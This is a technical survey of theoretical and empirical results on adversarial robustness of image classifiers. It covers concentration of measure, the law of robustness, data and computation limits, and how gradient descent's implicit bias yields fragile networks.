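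Localization is not sufficient for robustness, because two localized classes can still be close together. Consider plain grey images of 3,072 equal values, which form a line through the cube and have no volume. If one class contains the images darker than 0.4 and the other those brighter than 0.6, the classes are 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11, apart in the ℓ2 norm, so a classifier can withstand any perturbation shorter than 5.5. Higher dimension helps here because the same gap in brightness adds up over more values. But if the classes alternate from one brightness step to the next, they are only about 0.2 apart, and no classifier can be both accurate and robust at a radius of 1.

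Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Classes that are both localized and sufficiently separated always have a robust classifier. The previous section's construction from distances is a simple case of this. Pal and colleagues also study data that lie near a collection of low-dimensional flat surfaces. They show that a classifier using this structure has better guarantees, in some settings, than existing certification methods.

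### Comparing the limits with real networks

If concentration explained the fragility of image classifiers, the best networks would be about as robust as the theorems permit. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST by looking for a set of images that contains 1% of the digits but is as far as possible from the rest. They found one at an average distance of 6.59 by cutting off the end of the data along a direction in which the digits vary a lot. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. So the geometry of the digits would allow a network with about as many errors to be five times as robust.

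Fawzi and colleagues trained an image generator with 100 random inputs on two datasets and computed their limit for each. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, a perturbation of 36% of an image's typical length is, by their calculation, enough to change any classifier's answer for at least a quarter of the images. For the best of three networks, 1.4% was enough. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 10%, but 0.02% was enough for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. These limits may be too high, because the researchers had to estimate the generator's smoothness conservatively. When they measured changes to the generator's random inputs instead, which requires no such estimate, the limit for CIFAR-10 was 1.6%, and 0.25% to 0.36% was enough for the networks.

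Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method for estimating concentration from the images themselves, without a generator. They define intrinsic robustness as the highest robustness that any classifier with at least a given error rate could reach. They estimate it by searching for a set that has probability at least that error rate but grows as little as possible when every point within ε of it is added. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robustly trained networks fell well short of this limit in most settings. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, refined the estimate by searching among sets with a flat border, like the one Gilmer's group had used.

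The gap means that concentration alone does not force image networks to be as fragile as they are, though closing it may be impossible. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the calculation does not use labels. The search can place errors wherever they reduce robustness least, even where no sensible classifier would make them. The robustness limit for realistic classifiers could therefore be much lower than the estimates from concentration.

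### Higher resolution and easier attacks

MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain only tiny images, so comparing them with datasets of larger photographs changes the image content as well as the dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this problem in June 2026 by shrinking the same large images to several sizes. Their three datasets were VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 artificial images, where the task was to identify which of ten image generators had made each one.

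They first tested whether the classes are localized. For each class, they computed the volume of a box around all its images, with sides along the main directions in which the images vary. They expressed this volume as exp(−λn), so a larger λ means a smaller box for a given dimension n. Because the calculation needs more images than dimensions, they used only small images and created rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies until each class had at least 30,000 images.

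| Dataset | Average λ at 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

Even the smallest value of λ, 0.80 for 3,072 dimensions, corresponds to a volume of about 10 to the power −1,067. For classes this small, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist unless the perturbation changes each pixel value by about half the brightness range. The exact volumes are uncertain, since the 30,000 images of a seed class come from only 300 originals, and a box around a sample can miss much of the real variety. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to explain the attacks that succeed in practice.

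So the classes meet the necessary condition for robustness. It is unknown whether they meet the sufficient one, because testing the separation of real image classes is generally intractable, according to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

They then attacked trained networks at four larger sizes, using three datasets and four architectures, including one built on CLIP, a pretrained image model. They trained each architecture in the ordinary way, with adversarial training, and with two defences that clean up the image first, one by JPEG compression and the other by removing noise. This made 192 networks. For each, they recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the square root of this figure, in brightness steps, for the most robust network in each case.

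| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The networks became easier to fool with each increase in resolution. Measured by mean squared change, the perturbation needed was about 6 to 22 times smaller at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in every case except ResynthDB at the largest size, but adversarially trained networks also became easier to fool as resolution increased.

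Whether the attacks became easier depends partly on how we measure them. From the smallest images to the largest, the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.6, while the length of the images grew about sixfold. If the data filled the cube evenly, concentration would keep the total length of the perturbation roughly constant, and the mean squared change per value would fall 39-fold because the largest images have 39 times as many values. If the networks behaved like the limit for big MNIST, the mean squared change would not fall at all. The measurements lie between these two patterns.

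Forcing a network to give one particular wrong answer took a somewhat larger change to the input than forcing an arbitrary wrong answer. The mean squared change was 3.5 to 3.8 times as large at the smallest size, and 2.3 to 3.9 times as large at the biggest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that in an evenly filled cube the extra change needed becomes negligible as the dimension grows, as long as every class keeps a fixed minimum share of the volume. As with the other theorems for the cube, real images do not satisfy the density assumption.

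The researchers do not determine why attacks become easier. The cause could be high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the architecture of the networks. Even in untrained networks with random weights, outputs change more steeply as inputs get larger. The CLIP-based model resizes every image to 224 × 224, yet it too became easier to fool at higher resolutions, so larger network inputs cannot be the whole explanation.

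The proof for big MNIST suggests that geometry does not force this decline on every classifier. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to the most robust 64 × 64 network. Averaging never increases the mean squared size of a perturbation, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per value as at the lower resolution. For the seeds, that would be about 6.6 brightness steps instead of 2.2. The comparison is approximate because the researchers shrank their images by interpolation, not by averaging blocks. The averaging classifier would probably also be less accurate on unaltered pictures, as the networks for small images usually were. Averaging removes fine detail that an attacker can exploit but that can also help a classifier tell two classes apart.

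## How much size, data and computation robustness requires

The proofs that robust networks exist start from a complete description of the classes, and the networks they construct are far too large to build. In practice, someone has to find a network of manageable size from a finite set of examples in a reasonable time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known methods produce fragile classifiers:

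1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

Network size also matters because a robust classifier is useless if it has more parameters than any computer can store. Most theorems about size imply that robustness requires more parameters, though Yao holds that extra parameters do harm.

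### The law of robustness

Suppose a model with p parameters is trained on n examples of d numbers each, with labels between −1 and 1 and inputs of typical length about 1. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that if the model fits the examples closely enough to reproduce some of the random noise in their labels, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p).

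CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is 10 for a network with 1.5 million parameters and 1 for a network with 150 million. Memorising the labels takes only about n parameters, but a network with 50,000 parameters has a bound of about 55.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, 1 or −1, and the model must match all of them:

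1. Fix a function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. This means that f(x) differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the distribution.
2. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. The probability that f outputs that label is therefore at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants.
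3. About half of the examples have that label, so f fits all the data with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).
4. Among N such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). A fine grid of parameter values can stand in for all networks with p parameters of limited size, and the logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly p. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently L is at least about √(nd/p).

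The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost all about √2 apart, so we can place a smooth bump of radius 1 at each training point without changing the function's value at the others. Each bump is as high as its point's label. This takes n(d + 1) parameters and keeps the slope moderate. But a new random point also lies more than 1 away from all the training points, so the function outputs 0 there. It has memorised the data smoothly but learned nothing about new inputs, and the law does not cover performance on those.

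### What the law assumes

The labels must contain noise, because otherwise the true rule might be simple and smooth, and a small network could compute it. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, such as a normal distribution, or from a mixture of such distributions. Nobody has shown that photographs meet this condition or those of the earlier concentration theorems.

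The parameters must also be limited in size, because a single number with enough digits can encode a lot of information. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that can match at least three quarters of a set of random labels, even when the number of examples grows exponentially with d. Its Lipschitz constant is at most of order d^1.5.

Even when these conditions hold, the law bounds only a network's steepest slope. A network that is too small must be steep somewhere, but not necessarily near a typical input. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small.

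The proved constants are also tiny. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to more kinds of input, to models with several outputs and to examples that depend on one another. It restates the original bound with an explicit factor of at most 1/512. For normally distributed inputs, this factor reduces the bound for 1.5 million parameters from 10 to less than 0.02. The law therefore describes how the required slope changes with size, but doesn't give a useful value for a particular network.

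The lower bound is much weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a bound of order n^(1/d) for arbitrary bounded data. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound hardly grows with the number of examples.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with published results for MNIST, in what they call a highly speculative exercise. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the digits effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions, nd is between 1 and 10 million. For ImageNet, they estimated that robust networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained ones had about a billion. This estimate assumes thousands of effective dimensions, but they also cite a measurement of about 40, which would reduce the requirement to about 560 million parameters.

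For Yao's thesis, the direction of the law matters more than these figures. With more parameters, a model can fit the same data more smoothly, although training may not produce such a fit. The requirement also does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise, for example because training stopped early.

### Gentle slopes and new data

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer. If a model has mean squared error T on its training data and Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size at most ρ moves its output by at most Lρ, so its error on attacked training data is at most (√T + Lρ)². On new data, no model can have an expected error below the noise variance, σ². For example, if σ² = 0.25, T = 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the error on attacked training data is at most 0.04, but the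 expected error on attacked new data is at least 0.25.

A model that fits noise with a small Lipschitz constant L therefore looks much more robust on its training data than on new data. More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower bounds on L. For the whole class of functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). For the functions in that class that have a small robust error on new data, the bound also depends on ρ. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, so this work does not show that larger networks are more robust on new data.

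### Fitting noise exactly

In some settings, adding parameters cannot make a model robust if it fits the noise in its training labels. If two training inputs are 0.01 apart and have the labels 1 and −1, any model that fits both must have a slope of at least 200 somewhere between them. The construction with bumps avoids such a steep slope only because its training points are far apart.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, worked out how much fitting the training data exactly harms robustness, for every possible method. They assume that inputs are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional cube and that each label is the value of a smooth function plus noise. The attacker may move a new input by up to r, and the error is the squared difference between the model's output at the moved input and the function's value at the original input.

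If the model reproduces every training label, the attacker can move the input onto a nearby training point, where the output includes that point's noise. The average number of training points within reach is of order nr^d. While this number is small, the extra error is proportional to it. Once the number reaches about 1, the error no longer shrinks towards zero as n grows. When many points are within reach, the attacker can choose the one with the most noise, and the error grows like the logarithm of nr^d. More data can then make the model less robust, which Peng and Yang call a curse of sample size.

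The same rates apply if the model misses each label by no more than a fixed multiple of the noise level. The extra requirement disappears if the model may miss labels by a large enough multiple of √(log n), because the largest of n noise values is about that size and the model does not have to fit the noise.

Peng and Yang also ran simulations with 80 training points and a single input between −2 and 2. They compared a standard smoothing method with two methods that fit every label exactly.

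| Method | Median error without attack | Median error when the input can move by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Smoothing that fits every label | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| ReLU network that fits every label with the smallest weights | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The second method is almost as accurate as the first until someone attacks it. Ordinary test error can therefore hide the damage.

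This mechanism probably does not explain the fragility of image classifiers. If 50,000 images were spread evenly over a cube with 3,072 dimensions, the average number within 8/255 of a new image would be below 10 to the power −3,600. Real images are much more clustered, but the differently labelled CIFAR-10 images that Yang and colleagues compared were still several times farther apart than 8/255. A trained network might still spread the effect of a wrong label much further than the best possible method would.

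### Tasks that need exponentially large networks

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the network size needed for robustness on training data with the size needed for robustness on new inputs. It proves that a ReLU network with about Nd parameters can robustly classify N training examples from two well-separated classes, where d is the input dimension. Robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes.

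The proof uses a grid that divides each of the first d − 1 coordinates into ten steps. Each grid point has one of two labels, assigned in an arbitrary pattern, and its last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below it for the other. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate makes no errors. But an attacker can move any point to exactly 1/2 in that coordinate, so that only its position on the grid indicates its label. A robust classifier must therefore encode the label of nearly every grid point.

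With d = 3,072, the grid has 10 to the power 3,071 points. A network with a moderate number of parameters can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible label patterns, so for some patterns it fails on a constant share of the points. Li and colleagues derive a lower bound of more than 10 to the power 500 parameters, up to a constant. The bound holds for any model whose capacity to fit arbitrary labels grows at most polynomially with its number of parameters.

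The problem here is too little expressive power, the opposite of Yao's complaint. Li and colleagues conjecture that this explains the low robust accuracy of practical networks on new images. But the theorem shows only that some separated tasks are this hard, and the tasks used in the proof have no robust rule simpler than a giant lookup table.

If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, the required size grows roughly exponentially with k instead of d. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 for k on MNIST. This makes the exponent smaller, but the growth is still exponential. Their upper bound also covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, and real attacks can leave it.

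Robustness does not require exponential size when a simple rule separates the classes by a wide margin. If the last coordinate is at least 1/2 + r for one class and at most 1/2 − r for the other, the same linear classifier withstands every perturbation smaller than r, with only d + 1 parameters. In the grid example, points from different classes are far apart, but the classes almost touch along the last coordinate, which is the only one the classifier uses. We do not know which case real images resemble more. Li and colleagues leave open the problem of finding realistic conditions under which networks of polynomial size are enough.

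### How many examples robustness takes

Even a simple robust rule may be hard to learn from few examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two overlapping clouds of points. The label y is 1 or −1, and the input is yθ plus independent normal noise in each of d coordinates. The unknown vector θ has entries of typical size 1, and the noise has a standard deviation s of order d^(1/4). A single coordinate therefore reveals little about the label, but all of them together almost certainly identify it.

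A learner can build a linear classifier by multiplying each training input by its label and using the average of the results as the weights. The score of a new input, multiplied by its label, is then about d on average. One training example is enough for 99% accuracy if the noise is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4).

An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε can lower this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n examples, the noise in each weight is about s/√n. While this noise dominates the weights, the attack lowers the score by about εds/√n. This drop is less than d only if n exceeds about ε²s², which is of order ε²√d.

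No other method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to 1/2, no better than always giving the same answer. In this model, a single perturbation can cancel everything the examples reveal about the difference between the classes, so the same attack works against every algorithm. The number of extra examples needed is large but far from exponential in the dimension d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.

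The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with a pattern for its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if we first round each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1, we undo every perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

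On CIFAR-10, a robustly trained network correctly classified almost all of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. Both results are consistent with a shortage of data, although the theorem covers only the artificial clouds.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that if a known list of N classifiers contains a robust one for every version of a task, the number of examples needed grows at most with log N. A learner with unlimited time can test every classifier on the list. For a list of 2^d classifiers, on the order of d examples are enough. In the grid example from Li and colleagues, the list has an entry for every label pattern, so log N is on the order of 10^3071. A learner could only guess the labels of grid points it had not seen,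 so these tasks require impossible amounts of data as well as impossibly large networks.

### When the data are sufficient but the search is too slow

Testing every classifier on a list of 2^d takes exponential time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which a broad class of algorithms also needs exponential time. These algorithms use statistical queries, each of which returns the average of a chosen function over each class, with a small error, rather than individual examples. Gradient descent, the basis of most neural-network training, belongs to this class because it uses averages over examples.

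In the task, inputs look like normally distributed noise except along a few hidden directions. Along these, the values for one class cluster around a set of points, and those for the other cluster between these points. Both distributions match the normal distribution in their mean, variance and many higher moments, so a query that misses the hidden directions gets almost the same answer for both classes. One additional coordinate is 0 for one class and a small number for the other. A linear classifier can use this coordinate to separate the classes, but an attacker can erase the difference.

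A robust classifier exists, and a learner with unlimited time can find one from on the order of d examples. But any statistical-query algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of d, even if the answers are extremely precise. This theorem relies on no unproved assumption. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn believe that the task is hard for all efficient algorithms, but have not proved it. They say the most important open question is whether anything similar holds for natural data.

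Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the result to all polynomial-time algorithms under a cryptographic assumption. One class consists of random bits, and the other of bits from a generator based on the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart quickly, but a learner would have to break the generator. As before, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes the task easy for an ordinary classifier, but it remains hard for a robust one. The fast classifier that uses the primes may be only modestly robust, since according to *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) it corrects only a fixed number of flipped bits.

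The assumption, called quadratic residuosity, is that no efficient algorithm can recognise squares modulo the product of the primes without being given the primes. It is unproved, and an efficient method for factoring large numbers would refute it. Shor's algorithm is such a method for quantum computers, so the assumption can hold only for ordinary computers. The construction could use another generator with a secret key, and the theorem about statistical queries does not depend on factoring.

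Attackers also have limited computing time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs tasks for which some classifier has adversarial examples that efficient attackers can rarely find. Such a classifier can be secure in practice without meeting the definitions of robustness used so far.

### Existence, learning and computing time

A robust solution exists for every task used to prove these limits on learning and computing time, at least for small enough perturbations. The theorems of Li and colleagues rule out robust solutions only among networks of a given size. The law of robustness also concerns size, but it applies only to models that fit noise.

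| Result | Kind of limit | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Existence of a smooth fit to noisy labels at a given size | More parameters, or not fitting the noise |
| Li and colleagues | Existence of a robust network at a given size | A simple rule with a wide gap between the classes |
| Peng and Yang | Learning from finite, noisy data by close fitting | Looser fitting |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Learning from finite data | More examples, or rounding if the data are binary |
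| Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn | Computing time | Knowledge of the hidden directions |

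## How ordinary training produces fragile networks

The limits on size, data and computing time do not rule out the last explanation listed by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn. Robust networks may exist and be attainable, while the usual training methods produce fragile ones. Fragility could then be nearly universal in practice without being necessary. Most networks are already fragile at the start of training, when their weights are random.

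### One step flips a random network

A linear function f(x) = w·x whose weights w point in a random direction has output ‖w‖·‖x‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. The shortest change to x that brings the output to zero runs along w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, which equals ‖x‖·|cos θ|. In d dimensions, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d. For d = 3,072, a change of about 1.8% of the input's length is typically enough to reach the decision boundary, and 3.5% is enough for 95% of random choices of w. For an image whose values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, the 1.8% change amounts to about 2.3 brightness steps per value. A change of the same length in a random direction typically moves the output only 1.8% as far.

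A random function has no task, so this change in its prediction is not an error. As in the fragile linear model described earlier, the change does not involve kinks.

The same argument works for a ReLU network if its gradient hardly changes over so short a step. The gradient changes at every kink, but in a wide network with random weights only a small share of the units switch on or off during the step. Daniely and Shacham used this in 2020 to prove that random networks are fragile if each layer is much narrower than the one before. In 2021 Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri, Gidel and Tachet des Combes proved it for networks with one hidden layer. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, then extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. For any given input, with probability at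 least 1 − δ, a single step along the gradient flips the sign of the output. This step is at most c·√(log(1/δ)/d) times as long as the input, where c depends on the number of layers.

This holds only if depth is limited. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so changing the input doesn't flip the classification.

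Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, extended these results with a simpler proof. The proof is easiest to follow for units such as tanh, whose output changes sign when their input does. Rotating the input x has the same effect as drawing a different, equally likely first layer. One of the rotated copies of x is −x, where the network's output is the negative of its output at x. The output is therefore positive on half of the copies and negative on the other half. By concentration of measure, nearly every copy lies close to one where the output has the opposite sign. Only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can have any weights chosen independently of the first layer, a condition that training breaks by adjusting the layers to suit each other.

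For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, Daniely's bound guarantees with 95% probability that some perturbation about 20% as long as the input vector flips the sign of the output. For convolutional networks, the bound depends on the number of values at each position of the input instead of the total number. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, so the guaranteed perturbation is longer than the photograph's vector. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a convolutional network that takes pixels directly as input is fragile, although it may well be.

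### What remains after learning

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training, and fragile for the same reason. For linear classifiers, we can calculate how much of the effect remains after training. The learned weights combine the correct direction with an error, and the error behaves much like the random weights above.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, consider only perturbations perpendicular to the correct weights, which leave the true score unchanged. Such a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can change the answer at x if and only if ε·‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|, where w is the learned weight vector and w⊥ is its component perpendicular to the correct weights.

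Suppose that inputs are normally distributed in 3,072 dimensions and that the cosine of the angle between the learned and correct weights is 0.95. The classifier is then right about 90% of the time. But the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues implies that 92% of inputs can be perturbed by a tenth of their length in a way that changes the classifier's answer but not the correct label. With a cosine of 0.99, accuracy is about 95%, and 57% of inputs are still vulnerable. Better alignment reduces this share, but in high dimensions the weights have to be very well aligned for it to be small. More data helps align them, and so does a training penalty on the size of the weights, measured in a norm that matches the attack.

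### Why gradient descent settles on fragile networks

Too little data cannot be the whole explanation, because training can also choose a fragile network when a robust one fits the same examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give a small case. There are d examples in d dimensions. Example i has the value √d in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, and half of the examples have the label 1 and half −1. Two networks each have one hidden unit per example, which adds to the output if the example's label is 1 and subtracts from it otherwise:

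- In the first network, unit j computes max(0, 2xⱼ/√d − 1).
- In the second, unit j computes max(0, xⱼ/√d).

Both networks output exactly the right label for every example. In the first network, all units but one are far from switching on, and no perturbation shorter than √d/2 changes the answer. For d = 3,072 that is about 28, half the length of an example. In the second network, all the other units are exactly at their kinks. If an attacker adds 4/√d to every coordinate belonging to the opposite class, d/2 units switch on and contribute 4/d each, or 2 in total, which moves the output from 1 to −1. This perturbation is only 2.8 long, however large d is.

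Gradient descent tends towards networks like the second because it has smaller parameters. With the usual classification losses, the loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so the parameters go on growing after the network has classified every example correctly. What settles down is their direction. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had studied this for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that the direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions (the KKT conditions) for the problem

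minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i,

where θ contains all the parameters, Φ is the network's output and yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ. In a linear classifier without a constant term, the smallest weights that satisfy these constraints also place the decision boundary as far as possible from the examples. In a ReLU network the two goals can conflict.

Vardi and colleagues considered m examples of length √d that are nearly orthogonal, where m is not too large and each class has a fixed share of the examples. They proved that some network with one hidden layer withstands perturbations of order √d on all of the examples, but that in every network satisfying the KKT conditions, a perturbation of order √(d/m) changes the answer.

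Under the conditions, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples, with positive coefficients for the class the unit favours and negative ones for the other. Let s be the sum of all the examples, each multiplied by its label. Because the examples are nearly at right angles, moving a point in the direction −s lowers the input to every unit that favours the label 1 and raises the input to every unit that favours −1. The effects of all m examples add up, while the length of s grows only as √m.

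Apart from its sign, the same perturbation changes the answer for every example and for every network that gradient flow could reach, whatever the network's width. Similarly, one perturbation often fools a real network on many images, and often fools several networks at once. In experiments with random points, Vardi and colleagues used many more examples than the theorem allows, up to d^1.5. A single small perturbation still changed the answers for all examples at or near the minimum margin, which were at least 92% of the data. Changing the width from 100 units to 8,000 made almost no difference.

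The theorem concerns robustness on the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for new inputs. The data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, with normally distributed noise around each centre. A network with one hidden unit per cluster classifies new inputs correctly and withstands perturbations of up to √d/8. Gradient flow, once it fits the training data, also converges to a network that classifies new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) is enough to change that network's answers. With 100 clusters, this is a tenth of the distance the first network withstands, ignoring constants.

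If the clusters are tight, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate on these data as the trained network and withstands larger perturbations, of order √d. So neither the task nor the demand for accuracy forces the trained network to be fragile. Widening the network doesn't help, since the theorem of Frei and colleagues holds for any width.

These networks have only one hidden layer and are trained to convergence on artificial data. No one has proved that the same bias explains why deep image classifiers are fragile.

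### When the same bias favours robustness

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) examines what the hidden units learn on such data. If there are 100 cluster centres of length 1 at right angles to each other, 50 for each class, a ReLU network tends to learn only the average direction of each class. In effect, it adds up the input's components along the 50 centres of one class and subtracts those along the other 50. At a centre of the first class, the output is 1. An attacker can lower it to zero by moving each of the 100 components by 0.01 in the damaging direction, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. This perturbation has a length of just 0.1.

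Now suppose that each centre has its own unit, which outputs the cube of that centre's component if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The same perturbation lowers the correct unit's output from 1 to 0.99³, or about 0.97, and the 50 opposing units contribute 0.01³ each, or 0.00005 in total, so the answer doesn't change. Min and Vidal proved that the critical perturbation for K centres is about 1/√K for the classifier based on averages and about 0.71, regardless of K, for the one with separate units.

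Changing the activation function can make training more likely to produce separate units. Min and Vidal raise the ReLU output to a power p and rescale it by the length of the unit's weights. Early in training, each unit turns towards a weighted sum of the examples that activate it. With an ordinary ReLU, these examples count equally, so the unit ends up near their average. With p = 3, examples closer in angle to the unit count more, and the unit tends to settle on a single centre.

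In 2024 this was partly a conjecture. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the ReLU half in a closely related setting, for gradient descent starting from small weights. It also gave another remedy, training with labels that give each example's cluster instead of only its class. The same kind of network then learns the clusters separately, and the resulting two-class classifier is as robust as possible, up to constants. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved the other half. For normally distributed clusters with centres at right angles, gradient flow with the modified activation finds an optimally robust classifier without training on adversarial examples.

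The modified activation also helped on real images. Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, a task where each class contains five natural clusters. Robust accuracy rose with p, and accuracy on unaltered digits was slightly higher. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

Even when training converges to a robust solution, it can do so very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two ReLU units and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The most robust decision boundary is at 0. Gradient descent approaches it, but for almost all starting weights the boundary is still a distance of order 1/ln t away after t steps. Since ln(t²) = 2·ln t, halving that distance means squaring the number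 of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

The boundary's distance from 0 equals a constant set by the starting weights, divided by the difference between the two units' weights. That difference grows only logarithmically, so the effect of unlucky starting weights fades slowly. In linear models, methods that take larger steps as the loss falls are much faster. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in ReLU networks such steps may overshoot and switch units off permanently.

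If the bias of gradient descent is the main cause of fragility, changing the activation, the labels or the training procedure should remove much of the fragility without making networks less expressive.

### Fixing the architecture before the data

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that standard deep learning yields networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although networks that are both accurate and stable exist. Their theorem depends on the order in which we choose its ingredients:

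1. Choose a two-class rule f from a certain infinite family, and a perturbation size ε as small as you like.
2. Choose a distribution of inputs from another infinite family, which depends on f and ε.
3. Choose any architecture, meaning the number of layers and their widths, and a number of failures q.
4. Draw at least C·(q·P)^1.5 examples for training and validation together, where C is a constant and P is the product of (width + 1) over the hidden layers. (A second condition requires more examples for a higher probability of success.)

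Then, with high probability, some network with this architecture labels all the examples correctly. But every network with this architecture fails near at least q of them, under a perturbation shorter than ε that changes at most two coordinates. A network with a different architecture, one that depends on the data, is correct throughout a small ball around each example.

So for any given architecture, some amount of data is too much. But whoever chooses the network after seeing the data can always pick one that is large enough.

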